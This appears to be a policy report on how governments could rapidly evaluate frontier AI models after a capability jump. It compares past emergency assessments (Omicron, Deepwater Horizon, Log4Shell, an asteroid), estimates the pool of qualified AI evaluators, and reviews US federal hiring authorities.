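Extra experts would not have helped CISA at first. In April they would have had no model to work with, and in June they would have had the model but no clear instructions. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get access to the model.

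Extra people would probably have helped most with GLM-5.2. The weights were free to download, so separate groups could have worked on hacking, biology and hijacking at the same time. They could also have made and tested a copy without safety training, which is probably what a serious attacker would use.

Better test ranges are harder to build quickly. UK AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the strongest models from the rest, and that it would work on defended ones. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", the test that made the quick assessment of Mythos Preview possible, and Kimi K3 had finished it once. The test had lost much of its value in little more than three months, so a government that wants quick results has to keep people building new tests between emergencies.

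None of the published assessments mentions a government calling in outside evaluators for the occasion. Outsiders contributed mainly by supplying tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, CAISI drew its capture-the-flag challenges from an Arizona State University platform, and OpenAI wrote one of the science benchmarks. CAISI also ran tests on Inspect, UK AISI's free software. The private testers who attacked Fable's safeguards before its launch were working with Anthropic.

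Amazon's researchers affected policy more directly than any of these people, and it is unclear whether officials had asked for their help. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Amazon told the Washington Examiner that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

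## How fast have other new threats been assessed, and how good were the first answers?

Governments have made only a few hurried assessments of AI models, too few to show how long such assessments usually take or how reliable they are. Forecasters with so little data often use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest what will happen next. Four sudden threats from other fields can serve as one: a coronavirus variant, an oil spill, a software flaw and an asteroid. In each case, officials needed to know within days how serious the threat was, and later work makes it possible to check the experts' first answers.

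### The Omicron variant

COVID-19 cases began to rise in mid-November 2021 in Gauteng, the South African province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria. Laboratories there noticed that a routine test often failed to detect one of the virus's genes, which suggested a mutation. They sequenced eight such samples, and on 19 November the results showed that all of them belonged to a new lineage. The same lineage was then found in 29 of 32 routine samples from around the province. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) also reports that a laboratory in Botswana found it independently in that week's regular samples.

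South Africa reported the Omicron variant to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November 2021. Two days later, WHO convened its standing expert group on virus evolution and declared Omicron a "variant of concern", according to its *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021). The declaration came seven days after the first sequencing result. Seven South African sequencing hubs were already receiving random samples every week, and laboratories around the world were sharing genomes through one database. Even so, Viana and colleagues estimate that the southern African cases shared an ancestor from about 9 October, nearly six weeks before anyone saw the sequencing results.

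WHO was right to raise the alarm, since 87 countries had detected Omicron by 16 December. But its first answer contained no numbers, and its *Update on Omicron* (2021), from 28 November, left open whether the variant spread more easily than others. In January 2022, Viana and colleagues estimated that Omicron grew 5.4 times a week relative to the Delta variant (95% interval 3.1 to 10.1). They warned that this could be too high, partly because laboratories had deliberately sequenced samples that looked like Omicron. They also could not tell how much of the growth came from easier transmission and how much from evading immunity, because nobody knew how many South Africans were still immune to Delta.

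Laboratory results on vaccines against Omicron took about a month. *Omicron extensively but incompletely escapes Pfizer BNT162b2 neutralization* (Cele, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) appeared on 23 December. In January, *Neutralization of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron by BNT162b2 mRNA vaccine–elicited human sera* (Muik, Lui and colleagues, 2022) reported that antibodies from people with two doses were more than 22 times weaker against Omicron than against the original strain.

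Severity took longer to assess. A Norwegian study from late January, *Reduced risk of hospitalisation among reported COVID-19 cases*, compared 39,524 Omicron cases with 51,481 Delta cases and found a 73% lower risk of hospitalisation with Omicron. Nyberg, Ferguson and colleagues published a comparison for England, *Comparative analysis of the risks of hospitalisation and death*, in April 2022. Extra epidemiologists could not have produced these results in November, because thousands of people first had to catch the virus and either recover or go to hospital.

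### The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 and sank two days later. Oil poured from a broken pipe on the seabed. The government knew little about the leak beyond what BP, the company responsible, could film with its underwater robots. On 22 April the Coast Guard told reporters that the rig was leaking 8,000 barrels a day. The next day it said that no oil was coming from the well, although nobody had yet inspected the whole pipe.

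The most detailed account of what followed is the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft that the commission's staff wrote later that year. It includes these estimates:

| Date in 2010 | Barrels of oil a day | Who made the estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Coast Guard and BP | None published; the figure apparently came from BP |
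| 27 April | 5,000 to 20,000 | John Amos, head of the website SkyTruth | Public satellite images |
| 28 April | 5,000 | Coast Guard, from a government scientist's note | Speed of the oil from one leak, judged by eye |
| 1 May | 26,500 | Ian MacDonald, Florida State University | Coast Guard map of the slick |
| 13 May | 10,000 to 50,000 | Three university scientists, separately | BP's video of one leak |
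| 19 May | About 50,000 | Steven Wereley, Purdue University | BP's videos of both leaks |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 | Flow Rate Technical Group | Video, aerial images, oil captured at the pipe |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 | Flow Rate Technical Group | Mainly video |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | The same group and the Energy Secretary's team | Pressure sensor at the well, plus earlier data |
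| 2 August | 62,000 at first, 53,000 by mid-July | The same two teams | Pressure readings as engineers closed the well |

For a month, the government's figure was 5,000 barrels a day, about a twelfth of the true rate. It came from an unsolicited one-page note by a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He thought the oil was moving at 7 to 30 centimetres a second, used 15 in his calculation, and left out the second leak. He described the result as very rough and mainly wanted to warn officials that 1,000 barrels a day was far too low. The commission's staff found no sign that he was an expert in measuring deep-sea flow from video.

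Such experts existed, but they had no film of the leak to work from until BP released thirty seconds of it on 12 May. Within a day, three scientists had used it to make estimates well above the official one. Timothy Crone of Columbia University had already published a method for measuring flow from seafloor vents, and Wereley had co-written a book on tracking the movement of fluids in images. BP replied that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. Six days afterwards, once he had film of both leaks, Wereley made an estimate within about 15% of the later figure.

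The government was also an obstacle. The NOAA scientist had based his estimate on watching the leak, so the government seems to have had usable footage more than two weeks before outside experts did. It could have shared the footage with them or brought them in to help.

The government asked outside experts to help on 19 May, when it set up the Flow Rate Technical Group under Marcia McNutt, the director of the US Geological Survey. Wereley joined the group. *Deepwater Horizon Release Estimate of Rate by PIV* (Aliseda, Bommer and colleagues, 2010) lists academics from Washington and Texas and a specialist from NIST among the members of its video team. Eight days after it was set up, the group published a range of flow estimates that was three to five times too low.

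The error came largely from how the group combined and reported its results. McNutt's *Summary Preliminary Report from the Flow Rate Technical Group* describes the published range as the overlap between three methods. The video team had contributed only its members' minimum estimates. Several members had also calculated maximums above 50,000 barrels, but the team did not trust its upper limits enough to release them. The public therefore got lower bounds that looked like a best estimate.

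Better measurements settled the matter. Researchers from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution took sonar and acoustic readings at the leaks on 31 May, and later refined their estimate to 59,200 barrels a day. BP had approached them on 1 May about work that would have included measuring the flow, then cancelled it to concentrate on containing the oil. In June the Energy Secretary's team got BP to install a pressure sensor, and two days later the top of the official range reached 60,000. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* put the total at 4.9 million barrels, about 800,000 of which BP had captured. A peer-reviewed report in March 2011 kept these numbers, with an uncertainty of about 10% (U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011)). Crone's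 peer-reviewed total was similar, at 5.2 million barrels.

From the start, responders had a much better guide to the danger than the public estimates. On 23 April the Coast Guard and NOAA received a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, which they never published. Officials insist that they planned for the worst case throughout, so the low public numbers may have done little harm to the clean-up. But the commission's staff thought those numbers might have hindered attempts to stop the leak, and were sure they had damaged public trust.

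### Log4Shell

Log4j is free software that records what a computer system is doing, and programmers have built it into thousands of other products. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately told Log4j's volunteer maintainers about a flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, that let attackers run their own code on a victim's machine. News of the flaw leaked on 9 December. The next day the maintainers released a fix, and analysts at NIST gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, because it was easy to exploit and attackers needed no password or action by the user.

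That judgement held up, but the fix needed more work. By 28 December researchers had reported four further flaws in Log4j, and the maintainers had issued three more updates. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel set up to study major cyber incidents, describes defenders who grew tired of patching the same software repeatedly.

Defenders also had to find the software before they could patch it, and nobody had a list of the products that contained it. CISA, the US cyberdefence agency, started a public list on 13 December and invited companies and researchers to add to it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks, roughly what 16 people work in a year. A surge of staff could clearly have helped, although mostly with the repairs after the assessment.

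The forecasts of harm were less accurate than the severity score. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The Board was cautious about this conclusion because many organisations kept no record of such attacks, and security researchers had scanned so many systems that defenders struggled to tell the researchers from criminals.

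### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An automated telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers announced it 12 hours later, and three centres that calculate orbits, including NASA's and the European Space Agency's (ESA), then reported that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) counts 504 observations from 63 stations over the next few months.

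The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which coordinates observers worldwide, issued an alert on 29 January 2025 after the estimated probability of impact passed 1%, its threshold for alerts. NASA (2025) raised its estimate to 3.1% on 18 February and cut it to 1.5% the next day. By 24 February, the estimate had fallen to 0.004%, according to IAWN (2025).

The probability peaked without anyone having made a mistake. A few observations fit many possible orbits, and each new observation rules some out. As long as Earth lies within the remaining range, it takes up a growing share of that range, so the probability of impact rises, then collapses once the range no longer includes Earth. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), which gives a slightly lower peak of 2.8%, describes this rise and fall as an expected pattern. An official who followed only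 the headline number could still have thought that astronomers were becoming surer of an impact.

More astronomers would have done little to shorten those two months. A full moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and by then the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could find it. Many people searched old images for earlier sightings, which in 2004 had ended a similar scare over the asteroid Apophis within days. This time they found sightings only from the two days before the discovery.

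The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and ground-based telescopes could not see it again until 2028. In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used a space telescope to rule out the collision (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). Three groups within the team analysed the images separately and got matching positions.

### What the fast cases had in common

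| Case | First usable assessment | Who made it | What they already had | First answer against later evidence | What took weeks or longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omicron | 7 days after the first sequencing result | African laboratories and WHO's expert group | Weekly sampling, sequencing hubs, a shared database | Right to raise the alarm; no figure for spread or severity | Vaccine tests; enough patients to judge severity |
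| Deepwater Horizon | 8 weeks to an official range that included the true rate | Flow Rate Technical Group and the Energy Secretary's team | Methods for analysing video, but no flow meter at the leak | First two figures about 60 and 12 times too low | Release of video; sensors at the well |
| Log4Shell | 1 day after disclosure, 16 after the private report | NIST and the software's maintainers | Public code, a severity scale, channels for reporting flaws | Right about the flaw; many experts expected more attacks | Finding affected products; counting attacks |
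| 2024 YR4 | About a day to a possible impact date, 59 days to the all-clear | Three orbit centres and 63 observing stations | Sky surveys, orbit software, an alert threshold | Peak of 3.1%, then almost zero | Dark skies and time on large telescopes |

In the three fast cases, the first assessors already did that kind of work, with equipment they had used many times. They could get the evidence without asking whoever was responsible for the threat. They had also agreed beforehand on what to report, whether a category, a score or a probability. The Deepwater Horizon responders had none of these advantages when they tried to measure the flow, and needed about eight times as long as WHO.

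The fast answers were also narrow. WHO could say within a week that Omicron was worrying, but not how many people it would put in hospital. NIST could score a flaw in a day without knowing how many criminals would use it. The early errors went in both directions. The oil estimates were far too low, while many experts expected more attacks through Log4Shell than investigators later found.

Four cases are too few to estimate a probability, and these may not be typical, because they were famous enough to attract official reviews and scientific papers. They support only a loose forecast that experts with working tests and direct access to the evidence can often give a rough answer within about a week, while measuring the harm takes much longer. The British test of Claude Mythos Preview, published six days after the model's announcement, fits that pattern.

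### How far the comparison holds for AI

A frontier model that only its developer holds is more like BP's well than the asteroid, which anyone with a good enough telescope could observe. AI evaluators may be in a worse position than the oil scientists. Crone and Wereley made useful estimates from thirty seconds of film, but evaluators have to send a model thousands of queries and change their methods as they go, so they need the company's cooperation throughout testing. Models with published weights are closer to the asteroid, because outsiders can test them without the developer's cooperation.

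AI is harder to assess than any of the four threats because evaluators may fail to elicit everything a model can do. Each good sighting of 2024 YR4 narrowed the range of possible orbits, and astronomers could calculate by how much. Evaluators can't calculate how much ability they have missed. Log4j is a closer parallel, because researchers found four more flaws within weeks once they began to look hard. A model's test result is a lower bound on what it can do, like the minimum flow rates that the video team reported in May 2010. Readers of that report mistook the minimum for a best estimate, and an official could misread a test result in the same way.

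Evaluators also have no common unit for how dangerous a model is, whereas barrels a day and the chance of an impact mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. Two sound tests of the same model can therefore leave officials with different impressions. A shared scale would help, but its value may be limited. Log4Shell's score of 10 out of 10 reflected how easily an attacker could use the flaw but gave little indication of how much damage would follow.

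AI evaluators can copy a model, give the same version to twenty teams and repeat a failed test that evening, whereas astronomers had to wait for the Moon and epidemiologists for patients. With enough computers and the developer's consent, a government could fit weeks of ordinary testing into a few days. This would help it find out what a model can do, but to learn how many people will use the model to cause harm, and how well their targets will cope, it would have to wait for events and record them. Seven months after Log4Shell became public, investigators still had no reliable count of the attacks.

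## How many people are qualified to evaluate frontier AI?

The laboratories that detected Omicron and the astronomers who tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 were doing work they did every week. Far fewer people regularly test frontier AI models, and nobody has counted them. Judging from published figures, there may be anywhere from a few hundred to a couple of thousand, depending on the definition. A government that needs help within days could reach only a few of them.

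### Why nobody has a count

AI evaluators do not hold licences as doctors and accountants do, so a government cannot look them up in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, but Congress would have to create it.

The US government does not have a full list of its own experts either. Interviewees for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the Institute for Law & AI and its partners, said that no comprehensive database of AI security specialists with clearances exists and that agencies often cannot see what skills other agencies have. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Defense Department had trouble identifying its own AI workforce. NIST runs a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations that support its AI work,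 but officials would have to ask each member which of its staff can test a frontier model.

Companies are reluctant to say how many people are qualified to evaluate frontier AI, because a rival could guess a company's research plans from where its experts are concentrated. Any list of qualified people would also go out of date within months, because people change jobs and new researchers keep arriving.

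Who counts as qualified also depends on the task. A hacking test has a clear result, so it is fairly easy to tell who can run one. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so it is hard to say who is qualified to measure that. Evaluators' skills also become outdated. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

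General employment statistics are little help. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, lists estimates of the number of American AI workers that range from 40,300 to 285,235. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million US postings for AI development jobs since 2010. Most AI workers probably build or run AI products and have never tried to measure the limits of a frontier model.

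### Three ways to estimate the number

The simplest method is to add up the staff of organisations whose main work is testing models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey from September 2025, lists 31 technical staff at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, another independent evaluator. UK AISI's 100 or more technical staff and the 20 or so people at CAISI bring the total to about 170. These figures come from different dates, and some of the 170 are managers or engineers who rarely run tests. The total excludes people who test models inside AI companies, who are probably the largest group.

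Another method is to count the people who have written evaluation papers or system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with new models). Nobody appears to have published such a count. The nearest figure is from a neighbouring field, where the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, and many of them study policy and have never tested a model. Even a count of authors would miss people whose employers keep their work private and include people who helped with one experiment and then moved to other work.

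The third method is to survey the whole AI safety field and work out which part is relevant. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field at about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs. At its past growth rate of 21% a year, the technical group would reach about 730 by September 2026. Most of them study problems other than evaluation, such as how models work internally. The survey lists only three organisations under evaluation (METR, Apollo and UK AISI), with 100 technical staff between them.

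These numbers are partly guesswork. The survey's author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive estimate for each organisation. Some of the results look too low. The survey gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40, while the Institute for Law & AI says that frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. The author acknowledged that the survey could miss company staff who work on safety only part of the time. The survey also lists 10 people at CAISI, about half the real number.

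The survey's low figures for the companies and CAISI are evidence that it undercounts the field. Its upward revisions to past years' figures are weaker evidence, because they came partly from a change of method. The newer survey assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. One reader suggested, based on the revisions, that the survey still misses a third to a half of the field, which would put the true technical total for 2025 at roughly 900 to 1,200.

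### Where the experts work

*Building AI Surge Capacity* contains the most detailed map of American AI security experts. It covers only US citizens, the people eligible for clearances, and compares groups of employers without giving a headcount for each.

Frontier AI companies have the most people with the right skills, and those people know the newest models best. They are also the hardest for the government to borrow, because many are foreign nationals, their pay is far above government salaries, and much of it comes as shares, which creates conflicts of interest. Large technology and security companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike tend to employ more US citizens, particularly in security jobs that involve government contracts. Smaller AI companies usually pay less, so their staff would lose less income by taking a government salary, but they often hold stock too.

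Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), such as MITRE, the RAND Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are organisations outside government that exist mainly to serve it. A much higher share of their staff are citizens with clearances, and the government already has contracts with them. The Institute for Law & AI thinks they are probably the most accessible source of help in the near term, but too small to meet the need alone. Some of their expertise is in cybersecurity and defence systems, so an agency should check how many of their staff have worked with frontier models.

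University researchers know the theory well and seldom have shares in an AI company. The academic calendar gives them time for temporary government work in the summer, but a capability jump may come at another time of year. They are scattered across many departments, and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers soon move on. Many are not citizens, and few have worked under the pressure of an emergency. University research centres that the Defense Department sponsors, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, are easier to call on because they have long-term arrangements with federal agencies.

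Staff at independent evaluators and other nonprofit research groups may be the best match for the job. METR's staff, for example, design and run the kind of test a government would want. Nonprofit staff may also be more likely to be citizens than staff at large technology companies, partly because small organisations struggle to sponsor visas. However, there are very few people in these groups. Some other researchers work alone or have loose ties to several institutions, and can be free at short notice, but a hiring office might reject those with only a bachelor's degree.

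Consultancies could add more people. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a large government contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. The company's head of AI, Eric Syphard, said that many evaluations look only at performance and neglect things like how often a model writes insecure code. Booz Allen has a commercial reason to criticise other evaluations, but his remark is a useful warning that people who have evaluated AI may not have done the kind of evaluation a government needs.

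The people who know the newest models best mostly work at the AI companies, and they are the hardest for government to borrow. FFRDC staff are the easiest to borrow but may have less experience with those models, so a sensible team would include people from both groups.

### How a pool of 1,000 shrinks to four

Suppose a capability jump happens on a Monday and the US government wants outside evaluators working on classified material by Thursday. The table starts with 1,000 people in the United States who have the skills, a round guess based on the estimates above. Each row then removes the people who fail one more condition. All the shares are assumptions, although the citizenship share is based on a published figure. The last column shows how many people would remain after all the conditions if only that row's assumption changed.

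| Condition | Assumption | People left | Other plausible values (also assumptions) | Final number with those values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skills | 1,000 people | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 2 to 8 |
| US citizen | 41% | 410 | 33% to 60% | 3 to 6 |
| Has a clearance in time | 10% | 41 | 5% to 80% | 2 to 33 |
| No disqualifying financial interest | 40% | 16 | 20% to 80% | 2 to 8 |
| Free within 72 hours | 25% | 4 | 10% to 50% | 2 to 8 |

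Four people would be about the size of one of CAISI's six teams.

The clearance assumption changes the answer most. The 10% is a guess at the share of citizens with the skills who already have a clearance. If the government had vetted willing experts in advance, the share might be nearer 80%, and 33 people could start work. Vetting takes months, so starting on the Monday would be too late. The ranges are guesses too, but clearance still matters most when the conditions are removed one at a time. Removing the clearance condition would leave 41 people, removing the time limit would leave 16, and removing either the citizenship or the financial condition alone would leave 10.

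The citizenship share has the best evidence, though that evidence covers graduates rather than evaluators. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that 59% of the AI-related doctorates awarded by US institutions in 2022 went to people who were not citizens. Its definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include chemical engineering, and only 205 doctorates that year were in a field called "artificial intelligence". In computer science, NCSES's *Share of research doctorates, by citizenship status and field of degree* shows that 62% of the 2022 doctorates went to people on temporary visas.

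Citizens may make up a larger share of people now working in the field, because some foreign graduates leave and others become citizens. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025) cites research showing that at least 65% of each year's international science and engineering PhD graduates since 2000 have stayed in the United States. If 65% of the foreign graduates and all the American ones stayed, citizens would make up about 52% of those who stayed. Many good evaluators also have no doctorate, and non-citizens earned only 11% of AI-related bachelor's degrees in 2022. But even a 60% citizen share would raise the final number only from four to six.

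Multiplying the proportions like this is accurate only if the conditions are unrelated, and they aren't. People at FFRDCs are more likely to have clearances and less likely to own stock in an AI company. If all 41 people with clearances worked at FFRDCs and had no financial conflict, ten would be free by Thursday instead of four. The simple calculation probably gives too low a number for this group.

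The government could also give outsiders only unclassified work and waive both the citizenship and clearance conditions, which would make 100 of the original 1,000 available. Much of the testing of a commercial model needs no secret information, and CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified. Some questions would still need people with clearances, such as whether a model's advice on building a weapon matches classified information.

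### Who else will want them

The assumption that a quarter of the experts would be free within 72 hours may be too generous. After a jump, the company that built the model needs its own evaluators to answer officials' questions and strengthen its safeguards, and its competitors want theirs to check whether their own models can do the same things. The Institute for Law & AI expects employers to be reluctant to give up staff even for short periods, and warns that federal agencies could compete for the same people. If three agencies each plan to call the same 33 experts, the total available to them is still 33.

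The companies will also soon need more evaluators even when there is no emergency. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported the agreement in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that there is no date by which the auditors must finish, so a government cannot count on these people being available by a particular month.

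Some of this demand has already reached the small independent groups. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). METR, Apollo and Goodfire had only about 79 technical staff between them in the 2025 survey. Six METR employees, equal to about a fifth of its technical staff in that survey, are also to have employee-like access at Anthropic. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's steps towards working inside AI companies.

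State laws could add much more work. Illinois passed an auditing law in July, and a bill in Massachusetts would require each company it covers to undergo a yearly audit and, roughly every four months, an independent assessment of catastrophic risks. If the bill covered all six companies in the accord, it would require about 18 risk assessments a year on top of the audits. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills for a system that demanding, and that training more may take longer than many expect.

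The companies might ease the strain by hiring consultancies, which have more staff than METR or Apollo. But if they recruit from each other and from the independent groups, the total number of qualified evaluators stays the same. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who recently moved to METR, which gave METR another evaluator without adding one to the field.

An evaluator who already works inside a company might still be very useful to a government, because they know the model and have access to it, but they could help officials only if their agreement with the company allowed it. If it didn't, even a well-prepared government might have fewer evaluators than it expected. Suppose half of the 33 available people with clearances in the better version of the example were already working for the companies as auditors. About 16 would be left, or eight each for two agencies that both needed help.

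## Which laws let a government take on outside experts quickly?

Ordinary US federal hiring is too slow to respond to a capability jump, because agencies normally have to advertise a post, then score and rank the applicants. Three sets of rules let them skip most of these steps. Only two are open to people from AI companies, and one of those is hard to use at CAISI.

### Assignments from universities and nonprofits

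Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a federal agency can borrow staff from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and certain nonprofits, and the staff keep their jobs there. It can't use the act to borrow people from companies or to bring in independent researchers who have no employer. The agency and the lending organization decide who pays. A university could keep paying a professor's full salary, perhaps with a foundation's money, at no cost to the government. Borrowed staff may lead projects but can't supervise federal employees.

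*Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), requires that one of a nonprofit's principal functions be to offer research, advice or similar services "to governments or universities concerned with public management". This test is narrower than most summaries of the law suggest. The Institute for Law & AI expects METR to be eligible, and METR may well be, since officials use its research. But a nonprofit that mainly tests models for AI companies might have to show why it qualifies.

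Before a nonprofit can lend someone to an agency for the first time, the agency must check the nonprofit's founding documents and tax status. It can do this only once it has a particular person in mind, but the approval is permanent and other agencies may be able to rely on it. Universities are exempt from this check, as are FFRDCs on an official list. The person must also have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the organization lending them, which could exclude new recruits and researchers on short contracts.

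These assignments typically take three to six months to arrange, and sometimes a year. The agency, the lending institution and the expert must agree to written terms before work begins. The Institute for Law & AI thinks lawyers could settle one agreement within days, but that an agency dealing with many institutions at once might need two weeks or more. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. Either side can end it at any time, with 30 days' notice if possible, so a university that signed in advance could still withdraw during the emergency.

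### Expert and consultant appointments

Agencies can appoint experts from anywhere, including AI companies, under section 3109 of title 5 of the US Code. The section, *Employment of experts and consultants; temporary or intermittent*, allows this only if Congress has authorised the agency to do so in a spending law or another statute. Nearly all agencies have this authorisation. The work must be either temporary, lasting a year at most, or intermittent, with no regular schedule. An agency can retain an intermittent expert indefinitely.

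The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) defines an expert as someone whom others in the field regard as unusually skilled. One of its examples is a computer scientist who adapts advanced methods to develop a complex software system. An experienced evaluator of frontier models should easily meet that definition.

Experts' pay is capped at a daily rate, according to *Expert and Consultant Pay* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. The cap is based on a salary that was about $163,000 a year in 2025, or roughly $625 a day. Experts can also work unpaid if they agree in writing beforehand to give up any claim to pay, and they may then keep drawing their ordinary salary. An AI company's engineer would probably prefer that, but it creates a conflict of interest if the company built the model.

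The main difficulty is the limit on what work experts may do. According to *Appointment of Consultants to FACA*, a summary by the General Services Administration, agencies may not use these appointments for work that their regular employees perform, or to fill in during staff shortages. A surge at CAISSI would come close to breaking both rules, because its own staff test models all year and it would be bringing in experts to make up for having too few staff.

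Lawyers might find a way around this restriction. In 1991 GAO, Congress's audit office, described the forbidden work more narrowly, as continuous, full-time work that is the responsibility of regular employees. Two weeks of emergency testing would be hard to call continuous. An agency could also define the job as something its own team can't do, such as building a test for a new kind of ability. But inspectors general audit these appointments, and a cautious official might refuse to make one. An agency with no evaluators of its own would have an easier case, but would also be the least able to supervise the people it appointed.

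Agencies can use the same section to hire experts by contract. The American Bar Association's *Section 3109 as Statutory Authority* explains that a person providing personal services must be either a contractor or an appointed employee, not both.

### Schedule A appointments

Schedule A is a list of federal jobs for which OPM considers the usual competitive examination impracticable. It includes chaplains and lawyers, and several entries would suit AI evaluators.

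The quickest rule lets a US federal agency fill any position for which "a critical hiring need exists". Under the eCFR's *Excepted Service*, the agency can appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment by up to 30 more if the work is essential to its operations. It can't employ the same person under this rule for more than 60 days in any 12 months. Agencies don't need approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), as OPM confirms in *What hiring flexibilities are available for agencies to quickly staff critical positions* and in its guidance for pandemic influenza planning, *Human Resource Practitioners*.

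This rule would suit CAISSI much better than an expert appointment because it allows work that regular staff also do. It also covers longer-term posts that an agency must fill while it waits for a clearance, so a new evaluator could begin unclassified work during the background check. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks, but bases that estimate on how few steps the rule involves, not on a past case. Sixty days should be enough for a first assessment, but an agency can't appoint someone a year ahead and save the days for later.

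Other entries work better for a standing arrangement. One lets agencies appoint university faculty for scientific work for up to 130 working days a year without an agreement with the university, though doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers probably don't count as faculty. Another covers technical experts "for consultation purposes". A third covers exchange programmes with industry and allows appointments of up to four years, but an agency would have to set up such a programme well before it needed the people.

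Most Schedule A jobs can be on-call or intermittent, so an agency could appoint a professor in spring and call her in to work in autumn. Temporary appointments must normally end after two years, but this limit does not apply to intermittent work of less than 1,040 hours a year.

OPM can also add entries without asking Congress. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it let agencies hire response staff for one year, with a possible second year, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Surge Hiring Memo* (2021). OPM could do the same for AI emergencies.

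### Direct hire and volunteers

CAISI has used direct-hire authority to recruit evaluators for its permanent team. An agency using this authority still has to advertise the job and give priority to some federal workers who have lost their jobs, but it doesn't have to score or rank the applicants. One NIST job notice for direct hire offers an appointment that the centre can extend to four years. OPM has approved direct hire for technical AI roles through 2028. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the heads of many agencies can also approve it themselves for certain jobs where they find a critical need, as long as they tell OPM within 10 business days.

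Direct hire is better for building a team than for a two-week emergency, because the agency must advertise and choose among applicants it doesn't know. In an emergency, it might do better to call people it already knows. OPM's list of quick options includes rehiring former employees, and a former CAISI evaluator would already know how the centre works. In December 2025, CAISI invited experts to ask about guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits.

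Some people would surely offer to help for free, but the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to accept unpaid work. It has a few exceptions, including one for emergencies involving human life or property. That exception does not cover the government's regular functions unless stopping them would imminently threaten life or property. Officials could probably accept volunteers if criminals were already using a model to shut down hospitals. Their legal case would be weaker if the model had not yet harmed anyone, because the assessment would be meant to find out whether there was a threat. If the work qualifies for an expert appointment, using one with a signed waiver of pay is safer.

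| Route | Who qualifies | Speed | Pay | Permitted work | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
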